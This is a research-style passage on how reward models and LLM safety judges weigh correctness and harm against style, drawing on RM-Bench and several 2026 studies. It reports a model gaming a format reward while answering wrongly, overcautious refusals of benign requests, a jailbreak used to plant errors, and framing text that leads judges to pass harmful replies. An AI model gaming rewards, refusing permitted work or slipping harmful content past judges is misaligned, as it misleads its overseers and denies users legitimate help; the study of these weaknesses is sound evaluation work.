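In logged answers, correctness and polish tend to occur together, so plain correct answers and polished wrong ones are scarce. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate their effects afterwards. It uses votes from Compar:IA, a French site where people compare chatbots' answers. Models that used more bold text, lists and headings had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. A statistical correction for style reduced the correlation to 0.46, but no one can tell from the votes whether it removed a bias or part of a real difference in quality. The study concludes that finding out requires an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

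A test for a gate has to vary correctness as well as style. An experimenter could take a plain answer naming Jupiter as the planet with the shortest day, make a second version that says "Saturn" instead, and then add the same headings and bold text to a copy of each. This gives four answers to the same question, one for each combination of correctness and style.

### The four-cell contrast

Write $S$ for the average score of each version. The interaction between correctness and style is the effect of polish on right answers minus its effect on wrong ones:

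$$\Delta = \big(S_{\text{right, polished}} - S_{\text{right, plain}}\big) - \big(S_{\text{wrong, polished}} - S_{\text{wrong, plain}}\big).$$

For the capped grader, $\Delta = (10 - 6) - (2 - 2) = 4$. Other rules predict other patterns:

| Rule | Polish on a right answer | Polish on a wrong answer | $\Delta$ | Plain right against polished wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adds $w$ points | Adds $w$ points | 0 | Depends on the weights |
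| Hard gate on correctness | Adds points | Adds nothing | Above 0 | Right answer wins |
| Correctness first, then style | Raises the rank | Raises the rank | Any value | Right answer wins |

A lexicographic rule fixes only the order of the four versions, so $\Delta$ can vary. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and scores of 1, 2, 6 and 10 both follow the correctness-first order, but the first set gives a $\Delta$ of 0 and the second gives 3. The experimenter can use $\Delta$ to tell a gate from a weighted sum, but also needs the last column to recognise a lexicographic rule. Even then, the experimenter can't rule out a weighted sum with a very large weight on correctness.

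Crossing also reduces the number of scores the test needs. Differences in difficulty between questions cancel because every question appears in all four cells. If each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, then $\Delta$ for one question has a standard deviation of 3, and 144 questions (576 scores) bring the standard error down to 0.25. Logged data with 1% wrong answers took 14,400 scores to reach that precision for the wrong answers alone.

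Engineers sometimes use the same four combinations of correctness and format to specify how a reward should behave. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, describes a model that earned reward for format while getting the problems wrong. The guide recommends scoring a well-formatted wrong answer about the same as a badly formatted wrong answer, which amounts to multiplying by the format term instead of adding it. For example, if a right answer earns 1 and good format earns 0.2, adding them gives a well-formatted wrong answer 0.2. The product $\text{correct} \times (1 + 0.2 \times \text{format})$ gives that answer 0 and still gives a well-formatted right answer 1.2.

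### How RM-Bench crosses the two

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on such answers, using 1,327 prompts. For 129 general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make it insert factual errors. Human annotators checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered version contained an error.

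The 529 mathematics problems and 228 programming tasks contain no inserted errors. GPT-4o answered each one several times, and Liu and colleagues kept one right and one wrong answer, using known solutions and unit tests to tell them apart. Such a pair can differ in more than the error, because the two attempts may take different approaches. (The other 441 prompts concern harmful requests and refusals, which the next section covers.)

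Each answer then gets three styles. GPT-4o's original is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o removes the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarises that to make a concise one. Comparing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
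|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the correct answer the higher reward. Easy accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right when the correct answer has the richer style, normal accuracy is the share when both answers have the same style, and hard accuracy is the share when the wrong answer has the richer style.

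The concise style changes content as well as presentation. On the general questions, it shortens right answers from an average of 351 tokens (pieces of words) to 40, which removes most of their detail. An error inserted into a long answer might also be left out of the short version. In the detailed style, wrong answers to these questions are also longer than right ones, averaging 406 tokens. Adding or removing Markdown is a cleaner test of presentation.

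### Why the three accuracies can't reveal a gate

RM-Bench always compares a right answer with a wrong one, so it doesn't measure whether a reward model prefers a polished wrong answer to a plain wrong one. That comparison would be the most direct test for a gate.

The rewards themselves do contain the answer. Rearranging the contrast gives

$$\Delta = \big(S_{\text{right, polished}} - S_{\text{wrong, polished}}\big) - \big(S_{\text{right, plain}} - S_{\text{wrong, plain}}\big),$$

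so the interaction is the margin between right and wrong when both are polished, minus the margin when both are plain. Both are normal pairs, and averaging them together hides the difference. The table compares the capped grader with the weighted sum fitted to it earlier, which scores the four versions 1, 3, 7 and 9.

| Margin of right over wrong | Easy | Normal, both plain | Normal, both polished | Normal, average | Hard |
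|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped grader | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The easy, average normal and hard margins are identical. The easy and hard margins always add up to twice the average normal margin, whatever the four scores are, and the same holds with three styles. The three average margins therefore carry no information about $\Delta$. Accuracies are coarser still, because they record only which response scored higher. Running RM-Bench on a reward model produces all six rewards for each prompt, so the contrast could be calculated in a few lines of code.

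### Weak weights and missed errors

RM-Bench can still test a strict correctness-first rule. Such a rule ignores style when one answer is right and the other wrong, so a grader that follows it and detects every error should lose no accuracy on hard pairs. A gate would give the same result if plain right answers score above the cap, and so would a weighted sum with a large enough weight on correctness.

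If a reward model does lose hard pairs, it may be noticing the error and letting style outweigh it. It may also be missing the error, in which case even a strict correctness-first rule sees a tie and lets style decide. Suppose the model misses a share $m$ of errors. Among those pairs, it wins the easy ones, loses the hard ones and wins half of the normal ones by luck:

$$\text{easy} = 1, \qquad \text{normal} = 1 - \tfrac{m}{2}, \qquad \text{hard} = 1 - m.$$

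The best model in Liu and colleagues' tests, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Its accuracy on normal pairs implies that it missed 51% of errors, so a correctness-first rule would score 49% on hard pairs. An additive model in log-odds, with the richer style worth 1.1, uses the same normal accuracy to predict 90% on easy pairs and 50% on hard ones. The two predictions for hard pairs are nearly the same, but the additive model fits the easy pairs better because the correctness-first rule predicts 100% there.

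The formulas imply that missed errors alone can't push hard accuracy below $2 \times \text{normal} - 1$, even if the model doesn't always favour the richer style. A lower score suggests that style sometimes outweighs an error the model detected. This assumes that the model has an even chance of choosing correctly on normal pairs when it misses the error, and that a richer style doesn't make errors harder to detect.

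### Results from 2024 to 2026

In the first results, most of the nearly 40 reward models did no better than chance on hard pairs, and the Skywork model scored only 28.4% on them in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. Liu and colleagues concluded that many reward models are closer to models of style preference. By contrast, SOLAR-10.7B scored 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones, so it seems to have given higher scores to the plainer style.

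Reward models have since improved a great deal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 26 million carefully filtered preference pairs. One version, which also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed, averages 96.0%, apparently still the best published result. The table adds the lower limit from missed errors. The figures for the Tulu model come from *SteerRM*'s tests before any correction for style.

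| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Lower limit from missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 47.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 71.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 90.0 |
| The same, with reversed pairs added | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 93.8 |

The Tulu model falls 14 points below the limit, so missed errors don't seem to be its only problem. The best model is almost exactly at the limit. A strict correctness-first rule that misses about 6% of errors would produce this model's hard accuracy, but so would a gate or a weighted sum that weights correctness heavily.

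Other 2026 results are lower. *Skill-RM* (2026) averages 91.5% with a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a judge to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial before it decides. Their 8-billion-parameter version scores 76.1%, which they call state of the art, though their comparison leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Length and formatting normally count as immaterial. A judge that followed this instruction perfectly would ignore polish in both right and wrong answers, so its $\Delta$ would be 0 and it would judge every hard pair correctly without a gate.

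An average near 50% can mean that a grader detects nothing relevant in the content. A grader that always chose the response with the richer style would get all the easy pairs right, half the normal ones and none of the hard ones, which also averages 50%. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 50.8% for a judge based on text similarity, with a 95% interval that includes chance.

### Overruled in chat, undetected in code

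Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, report all three accuracies by subject, which helps separate the two explanations. They trained a reward model on Gemma 2 9B, then retrained it after reweighting the training pairs to weaken its preference for length and formatting.

| Subject | Easy, normal, hard before | Lower limit from missed errors | Easy, normal, hard after |
|---|---|---|---|
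| General questions | 90.5, 73.2, 29.9 | 46.4 | 65.5, 74.3, 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7, 60.6, 21.4 | 21.2 | 77.3, 58.4, 35.2 |
| Programming | 73.0, 52.2, 29.1 | 4.4 | 73.2, 52.9, 29.4 |

On general questions, the first model's hard accuracy was 16.5 points below the limit. So in about one hard pair in six, it seems to have detected the error and still preferred the wrong answer because of its style. This is direct evidence against a strict correctness-first rule in this model, and against a gate that caps every detected error below the score of a plain right answer. It doesn't rule out a softer gate, under which polish adds less to a wrong answer than to a right one. The shortfall doesn't appear in the model's overall results, which also cover safety prompts, because its overall hard accuracy of 42.4% is above the limit of 41.2%.

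In mathematics, missed errors are enough to explain the losses on hard pairs. In programming, the model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when the styles matched. A correctness weight close to zero would produce the same result, since an error that the model detects but doesn't penalise doesn't change the reward. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. For mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so much of the problem arose before any weighing of correctness against verbosity.

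The 36-point gain on hard general questions after retraining is weaker evidence than it seems that style had been overruling correctness. Once style no longer decides the pairs in which the model misses the error, the model picks the correct answer in half of them by chance. That alone could raise hard accuracy from 46% to 73%, even if the model treats the errors it notices no better than before. The same caution applies to *SteerRM*, which suppressed formatting features and raised hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six models, while easy accuracy fell by 5.1 points and normal accuracy by 1.0.

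High accuracy on hard pairs can also come from a bias against polished text. For comparison, *SteerRM* tested a cruder correction that subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the model's internal activity. The Skywork model then scored 81.5% on hard pairs, 54.0% on normal ones and 20.8% on easy ones. It now favoured plain text and could hardly recognise an error. Cao and colleagues' reweighted judges similarly did well by penalising length.

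### The few rewards in print

Published RM-Bench results seem to include only accuracies, not average rewards for each cell, but Liu and colleagues give three rewards from URM-LLaMa-3-8B as an example. A correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat gets 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the explanation wrong, gives 4.47. Adding a final clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raises the wrong answer's reward to 4.66.

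Extra length therefore adds 0.19 to the wrong answer, while the error subtracts 0.01. $\Delta$ can't be calculated without the reward for a longer right answer. If the clause also adds 0.19 to the right answer, the pattern is a weighted sum with hardly any weight on this error. If it adds 0.50, the model rewards length more in right answers but still rewards it in wrong ones.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives another worked example, in which a reward model scores answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" alone gets the highest reward. Adding a filler phrase before it or a true remark after it lowers the score, and so does adding a false remark. All the answers name the right city, so the example doesn't show how additions affect the score of a wrong answer.

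### Sarcasm and wrong facts

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested an LLM judge by changing answers in one respect at a time. The answers came from a strong fine-tuned Llama model on Arena-Hard-Auto. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each answer in three versions, one repetitive and bland, one as short as possible and one sarcastic, with instructions to keep all factual claims. To make an incorrect version, the researchers themselves changed one important fact in each answer, for example by turning "always" into "never". GPT-4o-mini then judged each version against the benchmark's baseline answers.

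| Edit | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

These 2024 judges punished an irritating tone far more than a factual error, but how they combined the two is less clear. The sarcasm runs through the whole answer while the error affects one claim, so the edits differ in size as well as kind. The judges may also have missed many of the errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had people insert false information into answers about Korean culture and other topics, and found that judges of that time often failed to detect it.

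Feuer and colleagues' judge also scored correctness separately. If that score fell sharply after the edit while the overall score lost only 13%, the judge detected the error but gave it little weight in the overall score. If the correctness score barely changed, the judge failed to detect the error.

The experiment has no answers that are both wrong and sarcastic, and adding them wouldn't help much. The separate losses for wrongness and sarcasm sum to 109% of the score, and because a score can't fall below zero, an interaction would appear under any scoring rule. Answers that are both wrong and bland would be more informative. These answers should lose about 21% if the two losses add, but 13% if a gate removes the effect of style from wrong answers. At a base win rate of 50%, that gap is 4 percentage points, about as large as the benchmark's 95% interval, so it may be too small to measure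 in one run.

There seems to be no published replication with 2026 judges, although some of them detect errors very well when asked directly. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had judges label answers as accurate or inaccurate under 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and never fell below 92.7%. If such a judge still lowered its score by only 13% for a wrong fact, it would probably not be because it missed the error. But detection depends on the kind of error, and judges did much worse on the small edits in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, so a replication would have to measure detection on its own edited answers.

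### Editing the inputs of reward models

For reward models, counterfactual edits come closest to the four-cell contrast. The researcher changes only one feature of a response and records how the reward changes. *SteerRM* uses 500 pairs of responses, each made by having GPT-4.1 mini write a response in Markdown and then remove only the markup. The difference in reward within a pair is the effect of formatting. *SteerRM* doesn't measure that effect separately for right and wrong responses.

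Its politeness test added small polite phrases only to the rejected responses. This lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, so politeness raises the rewards of worse responses enough to overturn some verdicts. Testing whether it raises the rewards of better responses more would require adding the same phrases to those too.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose reasons why one response got a higher reward than another, such as a particular habit of wording, and test each reason with two edits. One edit adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, and the other removes it from the higher-scoring one. For the reward model FsfairX, additions based on the best explainer's reasons raised the reward in 65% of cases, removals lowered it in 59%, and both edits worked in 48%.

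The higher success rate for additions to the weaker response does not rule out a gate. "Weaker" here means lower reward, and a polished wrong answer can easily be the higher-scoring of the two. The figures also count how often the reward moved in the expected direction, not how far, so an edit that added 0.1 to every wrong answer and 4 to every right one would have a 100% success rate on both.

When He and colleagues use these reasons to correct a reward model, they insert the superficial behaviour into rejected responses only and train the model to keep preferring the chosen ones. The model can learn this by giving the behaviour less weight everywhere, or by ignoring it only in worse responses, which would be a gate. Both solutions would fit their training pairs. Testing the corrected model on correct answers with and without the behaviour would show which one it had learned.

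*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had a language model reword every response without changing its meaning, and the reward models' preferences stayed the same. This is good evidence that the reward models weren't relying on particular phrases in that benchmark. It is weaker evidence about how correctness and style interact, because rewording both responses doesn't necessarily make either one more polished.

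Automatic rewriting can change more than the intended feature. For example, a model asked to add bold text may also tidy the grammar. He et al. cite a correction by Reber et al. that rewrites each response twice, first removing the feature and then restoring it. The researcher compares the two rewritten versions, so that both have been through the rewriting model. A four-cell experiment could use the same method for right and wrong answers.

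### The missing cell

Few recent studies come close to estimating the interaction, and no published one seems to report it for correctness and style. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) covers three of the four combinations of correctness and style. Its judges compare a factual answer in plain text with the same answer after a Markdown bullet, and separately compare a factual answer with an invented one. It does not test the invented answer with a bullet.

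*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) runs a full factorial experiment on a judge, but it varies what the judge sees rather than the correctness and style of the answers. It switches four of the judge's inputs on and off, including the question and the source document, and tests all 16 combinations on the same 166 answers, for a total of 2,656 judgments. Crossing correctness and style on RM-Bench's 129 general questions would take only 516 scores. With the noise assumed earlier, the standard error of $\Delta$ would be 0.26 points on a 1–10 scale.

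Reward models have no common scale, so a $\Delta$ of 0.5 means little by itself. Dividing the effect of polish on wrong answers by its effect on right answers gives a ratio that can be compared across models, provided that polish clearly raises the scores of right answers. The ratio is 1 for a weighted sum and 0 for a hard gate.

The analyst would also want to look separately at errors that the grader detects, since missed errors make a gate look weaker. An LLM judge can be asked separately whether the answer is correct. A reward model can't answer questions, but with RM-Bench's three styles the analyst can check whether it scores the concise right answer above the concise wrong one, then calculate $\Delta$ from the detailed versions with and without Markdown. Using the plain pair from $\Delta$ for this check would bias $\Delta$ downwards and could hide a gate, because that pair's margin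 enters $\Delta$ with a minus sign and the check would keep the prompts on which it happened to be large.

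## Experiments and audits on safety violations

Extra detail elsewhere in a response doesn't make a factual error worse, but detail that would normally improve an answer can make a harmful one more harmful. Step-by-step instructions for robbing a bank, for example, are more dangerous than a vague outline. A grader that scores for safety may therefore deduct points for detail in a harmful answer instead of just withholding credit for it.

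### When detail lowers the score

Suppose a grader gives a vague answer to a benign request a 6 and a detailed one an 8, but gives a vague answer to a harmful request a 4 and a detailed one a 2. Detail adds two points in the first case and removes two in the second. With equal numbers of the four kinds of answer, the effects cancel, and least squares gives

$$S = 7 - 4 \times \text{harmful} + 0 \times \text{detailed}.$$

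R² is 0.80, and a researcher will conclude from the weights that the grader ignores detail, although detail changes every score by two points.

If a share $q$ of the requests is harmful and detail is equally common in both groups, a regression gives detail a weight of $2(1-q) - 2q = 2 - 4q$. With 10% harmful requests, the weight is 1.6. Harmful requests are rare in most data, so the weight will usually be positive, which is wrong for the harmful requests that a safety auditor cares about. The effect of detail on faulty answers divided by its effect on sound ones is −1 here, compared with 0 for a hard gate, so no increasing link function can fix the additive model.

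Some written rubrics contain this reversal. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a judge score responses to risky situations from −2 to +2. A response that recognises the risk gets +1 if its alternatives are too general and +2 if they are specific and actionable. A response that makes the risk easier to carry out gets −1 for low-detail advice and −2 for steps or scripts that largely complete the dangerous plan. Every item in this benchmark involves a risk, so whether being specific adds or subtracts a point depends on what the response does. The judge was given this rule but may not apply it evenly.

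Other safety rubrics use a simpler non-additive rule. For example, the rubric in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) has the judge assign the highest severity that applies rather than sum points.

Refusal is another feature that should count for or against a response depending on whether the request is harmful. *WildReward* (2026), which builds reward-model training data from real conversations, has a language model label each refusal as correct or false according to whether the user's query was harmful. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a separate reward for harmless prompts, calculated as the average of a reward model's score and a judge's rating of how far the response refuses.

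### Refusal against compliance in reward models

RM-Bench has 441 safety prompts. For 284 harmful requests, Liu and colleagues paired a refusal from GPT-4o with a harmful answer from a model without safety training. The other 157 requests sound alarming but are benign, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these, the better response is a full answer, and the worse one is a refusal from GPT-4o, which was told to be overcautious.

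Both harmful and benign requests are necessary, because a reward model that always scored refusals higher would do very well on the harmful requests and badly on the benign ones. Liu and colleagues' 2024 results show this pattern for StableLM-2-12B-chat, which chose correctly in 99% of normal pairs on harmful requests and in only 38% on benign ones.

The table gives easy, normal and hard accuracy for the reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained on Gemma 2 9B, for two retrained versions of that reward model, and for an older 13-billion-parameter Tulu model that Liu and colleagues tested.

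| Reward model | Benign requests (should answer) | Harmful requests (should refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 2026 | 96.3, 92.2, 74.9 | 99.1, 98.6, 96.9 |
| Retrained with one target for all subjects | 52.2, 75.4, 89.1 | 92.8, 99.4, 99.8 |
| Retrained with a target for each subject | 94.6, 93.2, 84.7 | 98.3, 98.0, 97.7 |
| Tulu 13B, preference mix, 2024 | 87.9, 88.3, 78.3 | 32.2, 68.8, 93.9 |

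On harmful requests, the first model misranks only 3% of hard pairs, in which the harmful answer has the richer style. Concise responses to the safety prompts average under 30 tokens, and Markdown ones about 400. Length and formatting therefore rarely outweigh harm in this model's scores, although it misranked most hard pairs in mathematics.

A gate would produce that result, but so would a very large weight on harm or a rule that compares responses on safety first. Bad responses are also much easier to detect on safety prompts. Liu and colleagues found that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's separate correctness score clearly distinguished good responses from bad ones only on these prompts, where one response refuses and the other complies.

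On benign requests, however, hard accuracy is 74.9%, below the lower limit from missed errors, which is calculated as before ($2 \times 92.2 - 100 = 84.4$). That limit assumes the model guesses when it misses the difference. If it instead mistook some benign requests for harmful ones and always preferred the refusal, it would lose those pairs in every style, and hard accuracy would stay near 92%. The observed accuracy is below both figures, so under either assumption the model sometimes prefers an elaborate refusal to a short answer that it would otherwise rank higher.

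Some of that preference may be reasonable, because a longer refusal can be more helpful. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, about attacking a base in a video game, the concise refusal is a single sentence, while the Markdown version adds advice on teamwork and respect for other players.

### One length penalty, two kinds of request

The first retraining applied a single correction for style to both kinds of request. It raised hard accuracy on benign requests by 14 points but cut easy accuracy by 44. In normal pairs, accuracy fell by 17 points on benign requests and rose slightly on harmful ones. A penalty on length would have this effect, because refusals are usually shorter than answers. It would favour refusals for both kinds of request, although refusing is correct only for the harmful ones.

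Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the 44-point loss to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred response was a full answer and the rejected response was a refusal at most half as long. The retraining had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Restoring them to full weight reduced the loss to 13 points. Setting targets for each subject separately, as in the third row of the table, avoided most of the loss without restoring any weights, though it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 more.

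The accuracies also offer an indirect test for a change of sign. Write $R$ for the reward of a refusal and $H$ for the reward of a harmful answer, each in a plain or a rich style. The margin in favour of the refusal is $R_{\text{rich}} - H_{\text{plain}}$ in easy pairs and $R_{\text{plain}} - H_{\text{rich}}$ in hard ones. The first minus the second is

$$(R_{\text{rich}} - R_{\text{plain}}) + (H_{\text{rich}} - H_{\text{plain}}),$$

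the effect of richer style on refusals plus its effect on harmful answers. If accuracy is much higher on hard pairs than on easy ones, this sum is probably negative.

On harmful requests, the Tulu model's accuracy was 32.2% on easy pairs and 93.9% on hard ones. On general questions, it was 88.7% on easy pairs and 20.6% on hard ones. This suggests that richer style raised the model's rewards for ordinary answers, but in the harmful pairs lowered them for either the harmful answers or the refusals, which might have read as lectures when detailed. Comparing its rewards for plain and detailed harmful answers would show which. The 2026 Gemma model has no such reversal, as its accuracy on harmful requests is slightly higher on easy pairs than on hard ones.

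A reward model's penalty for harm depends heavily on its training data. Liu and colleagues tested four Tulu 13B reward models, each trained on about 60,000 preference pairs from a different source. On harmful requests, the model trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, scored 90% on normal pairs, where the two answers match in style, and 88% on hard pairs. The model trained on answers from the question site Stack Exchange scored 49% and 17%, and the one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, scored 46% and 8%. These last two couldn't reliably prefer a refusal to a harmful answer even on normal pairs, so they had no penalty for harm that style could outweigh.

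### Harm that a judge discounts and harm it misses

As with factual errors, an LLM judge may pass a harmful reply because it let some other quality outweigh the harm or because it missed the harm altogether. The first problem requires a different scoring rule, and the second requires better detection.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety verdicts depend on how a reply sounds. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, added short framing text around each without changing the reply itself, and compared the verdicts of eight judges before and after. For most of the judges, they also measured how often verdicts changed on identical input, because those changes could be mistaken for an effect of the framing.

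Most judges rarely changed their correct verdicts on harmful replies when the researchers added text. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, changed at most 0.4% of them. But GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% in the worst case, compared with 0.5% when given the same input again. One guard model, a classifier built to filter unsafe content, changed up to 12.3%, while another changed at most 1.2%, which is within its normal variation. Human annotators reviewed a sample of 100 changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge.

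The largest changes came from text that added a claim. Text that changed only the tone altered 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of the weaker guard's, and no more than 0.6% for any other LLM judge. Some additions made judges stricter, so they caught harmful replies they had previously passed.

These results suggest that a pleasant tone doesn't make up for a safety violation, but they don't establish a gate. The harmful replies were mostly blatant, and the judges answered only yes or no. If a pleasant tone slightly reduced a large penalty for harm, the judges would still mark a blatantly harmful reply unsafe. Tests with borderline replies or graded scores would reveal a small trade-off.

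Zhou and colleagues' most useful comparison tests GPT-4o-mini with two prompts. When a shorter prompt told it to grade only actionable harmful content, its worst error rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%, so it could recognise the harm in most of the replies it had passed. This suggests that it had noticed the harm the first time but discounted it, though the new prompt may instead have made it read the content more carefully. The first prompt had also told it to judge content and not tone, so telling a judge to ignore a criterion doesn't guarantee that the criterion won't affect the score.

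The judges that used these prompts also reported whether each reply was a refusal. If a judge passes a harmful reply and calls it a refusal, it has probably misread the reply. If it recognises that the reply complies with the request and still passes it, it is more likely to be discounting the violation. A separate call asking directly whether the reply contains usable harmful content would be a cleaner check.

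Repeating the call doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini's worst error rate was still 18.2% after a majority vote over three runs. The weaker guard made almost exactly the same errors each time, so its consistency is not evidence that it detects the harm.

An earlier study, *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), found much stronger effects of tone, but mainly when the responses differed in little else. It asked 11 judges, from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, which of two responses was safer. When the responses were identical except for apologetic wording, nine judges favoured the apologetic one, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. One had almost no preference, and one strongly favoured the version without the apology. When the responses came from different models, the same wording shifted the win rate by at most 15 points.

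Tone therefore acted much like a tie-breaker. A lexicographic rule with safety first would produce this pattern, but so would a weighted sum with a small weight on tone, because even a small weight decides a comparison when nothing else differs. Under a gate, tone should have no effect between two equally harmful responses, so testing for a gate would require separate results for harmful and harmless pairs. Larger models weren't consistently less sensitive. Longer wording with the same meaning hurt a response more often than it helped.

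### Tightening, loosening and rewording the policy

A safety gate also needs a rule for what passes and what fails, which is usually a written policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested what happens when that policy changes. They gave judges the same records of AI agents' actions under different policies, and the judges marked each agent's behaviour safe or unsafe.

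Weng and colleagues had a language model reword sentences, swap in synonyms or move exceptions to the front of the policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators had to agree that force, scope, exceptions and three other aspects were unchanged. The researchers also deliberately varied how strict the policy was. For example, a strict policy prohibited "any violation", while its lenient counterpart covered the same risks but prohibited only "clear and significant violations". They ran the original prompt three times to measure how often each judge's verdict changed between runs, and subtracted that rate from the rate of changes after rewording.

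| Judge | Disagreement with itself | Extra changes from rewording | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies, 515 went from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly respond to the policy and move their threshold in the right direction. Loosening the policy changed at least 32% of verdicts for every judge, while rewording it changed at most 7.6% beyond the usual disagreement. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength.

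The size of the strict-to-lenient shift is harder to interpret. Human annotators gave different labels under strict and lenient standards in half of the main sample from this benchmark, but such cases make up only about a tenth of the full benchmark. If the 200 cases in this test had the same balance as the main sample, a judge that matched the annotators would change about 50% of its verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2 would then move its threshold too far and Claude Haiku 4.5 not far enough. All of the rates would probably be lower on ordinary data.

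A hard gate can look soft when scores are pooled across policies with different safety thresholds. Suppose a judge gives a 2 to every response it considers unsafe, and otherwise gives plain responses a 6 and polished ones a 10. If a borderline response fails a strict policy but passes a lenient one, polish adds nothing to its score under the strict policy and four points under the lenient one. Pooling equal numbers of scores from both policies gives an average gain of two points, even though the judge always gives either full credit for polish or none.

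Rewording matters less, but it does affect clear cases. Of the verdict changes that Weng and colleagues observed under rewritten policies, 18% to 43% involved an equivalent rewrite and a case on which the human labels agreed. The figure was 31% for GPT-5.6-sol, but rewording caused no more changes in that judge than repeating the same prompt, so those changes may be random. For three of the smaller judges, moving the exceptions changed 6% to 9% of verdicts beyond the baseline. Stability also depends on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to rewording under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second one.

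*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) found larger differences from wording alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to 400 harmful requests under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. It marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, depending on the prompt. Even among prompts with the same structure and framing, the share marked harmful varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

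Most of this instability comes from copyright requests. Across the six models, the share of copyright responses marked harmful varied by 39.6 points, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests are a quarter of the benchmark, so they can move the overall rate by about 10 points, while the other six categories together can move it by less than 3. People also disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so a fixed threshold would be surprising there. Sonnet marked no harassment response harmful under any prompt, so those verdicts don't show where its threshold lies.

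Half of Zhang's prompts gave the judge a veto rule: split the response into claims and mark the whole response harmful if any claim gave dangerous, usable information. The other half asked for one overall assessment. If harmless material offset dangerous claims in the overall assessment, the judge should mark fewer responses harmful than under the veto rule. It marked slightly more under the overall assessment, 13.6% compared with 10.7%. The difference is small compared with the effect of rewording, and the judge may miss harm that appears only when the claims are combined if it splits a response. Still, these results show no sign that harmless material led the judge to overlook dangerous claims.

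## Graders given a written cap or pass rule

When a grader has a written scoring rule, researchers can check whether the scores follow it and whether a regression on the scores would have recovered the rule.

### Chemistry marks from a points scheme

*Autorubric* reanalyses 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions. For each answer, teaching assistants had ticked yes-or-no criteria (27 across the four questions) and given a total mark. The data don't record how many points each criterion was worth, so *Autorubric* estimated the points by least squares from the total marks, after subtracting any manual adjustments.

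| Question | Criteria | R² | Estimated points per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionisation energies | 8 | 0.994 | 0.95 to 1.97 |
| Light absorption | 6 | 0.986 | 0.96 to 2.04 |
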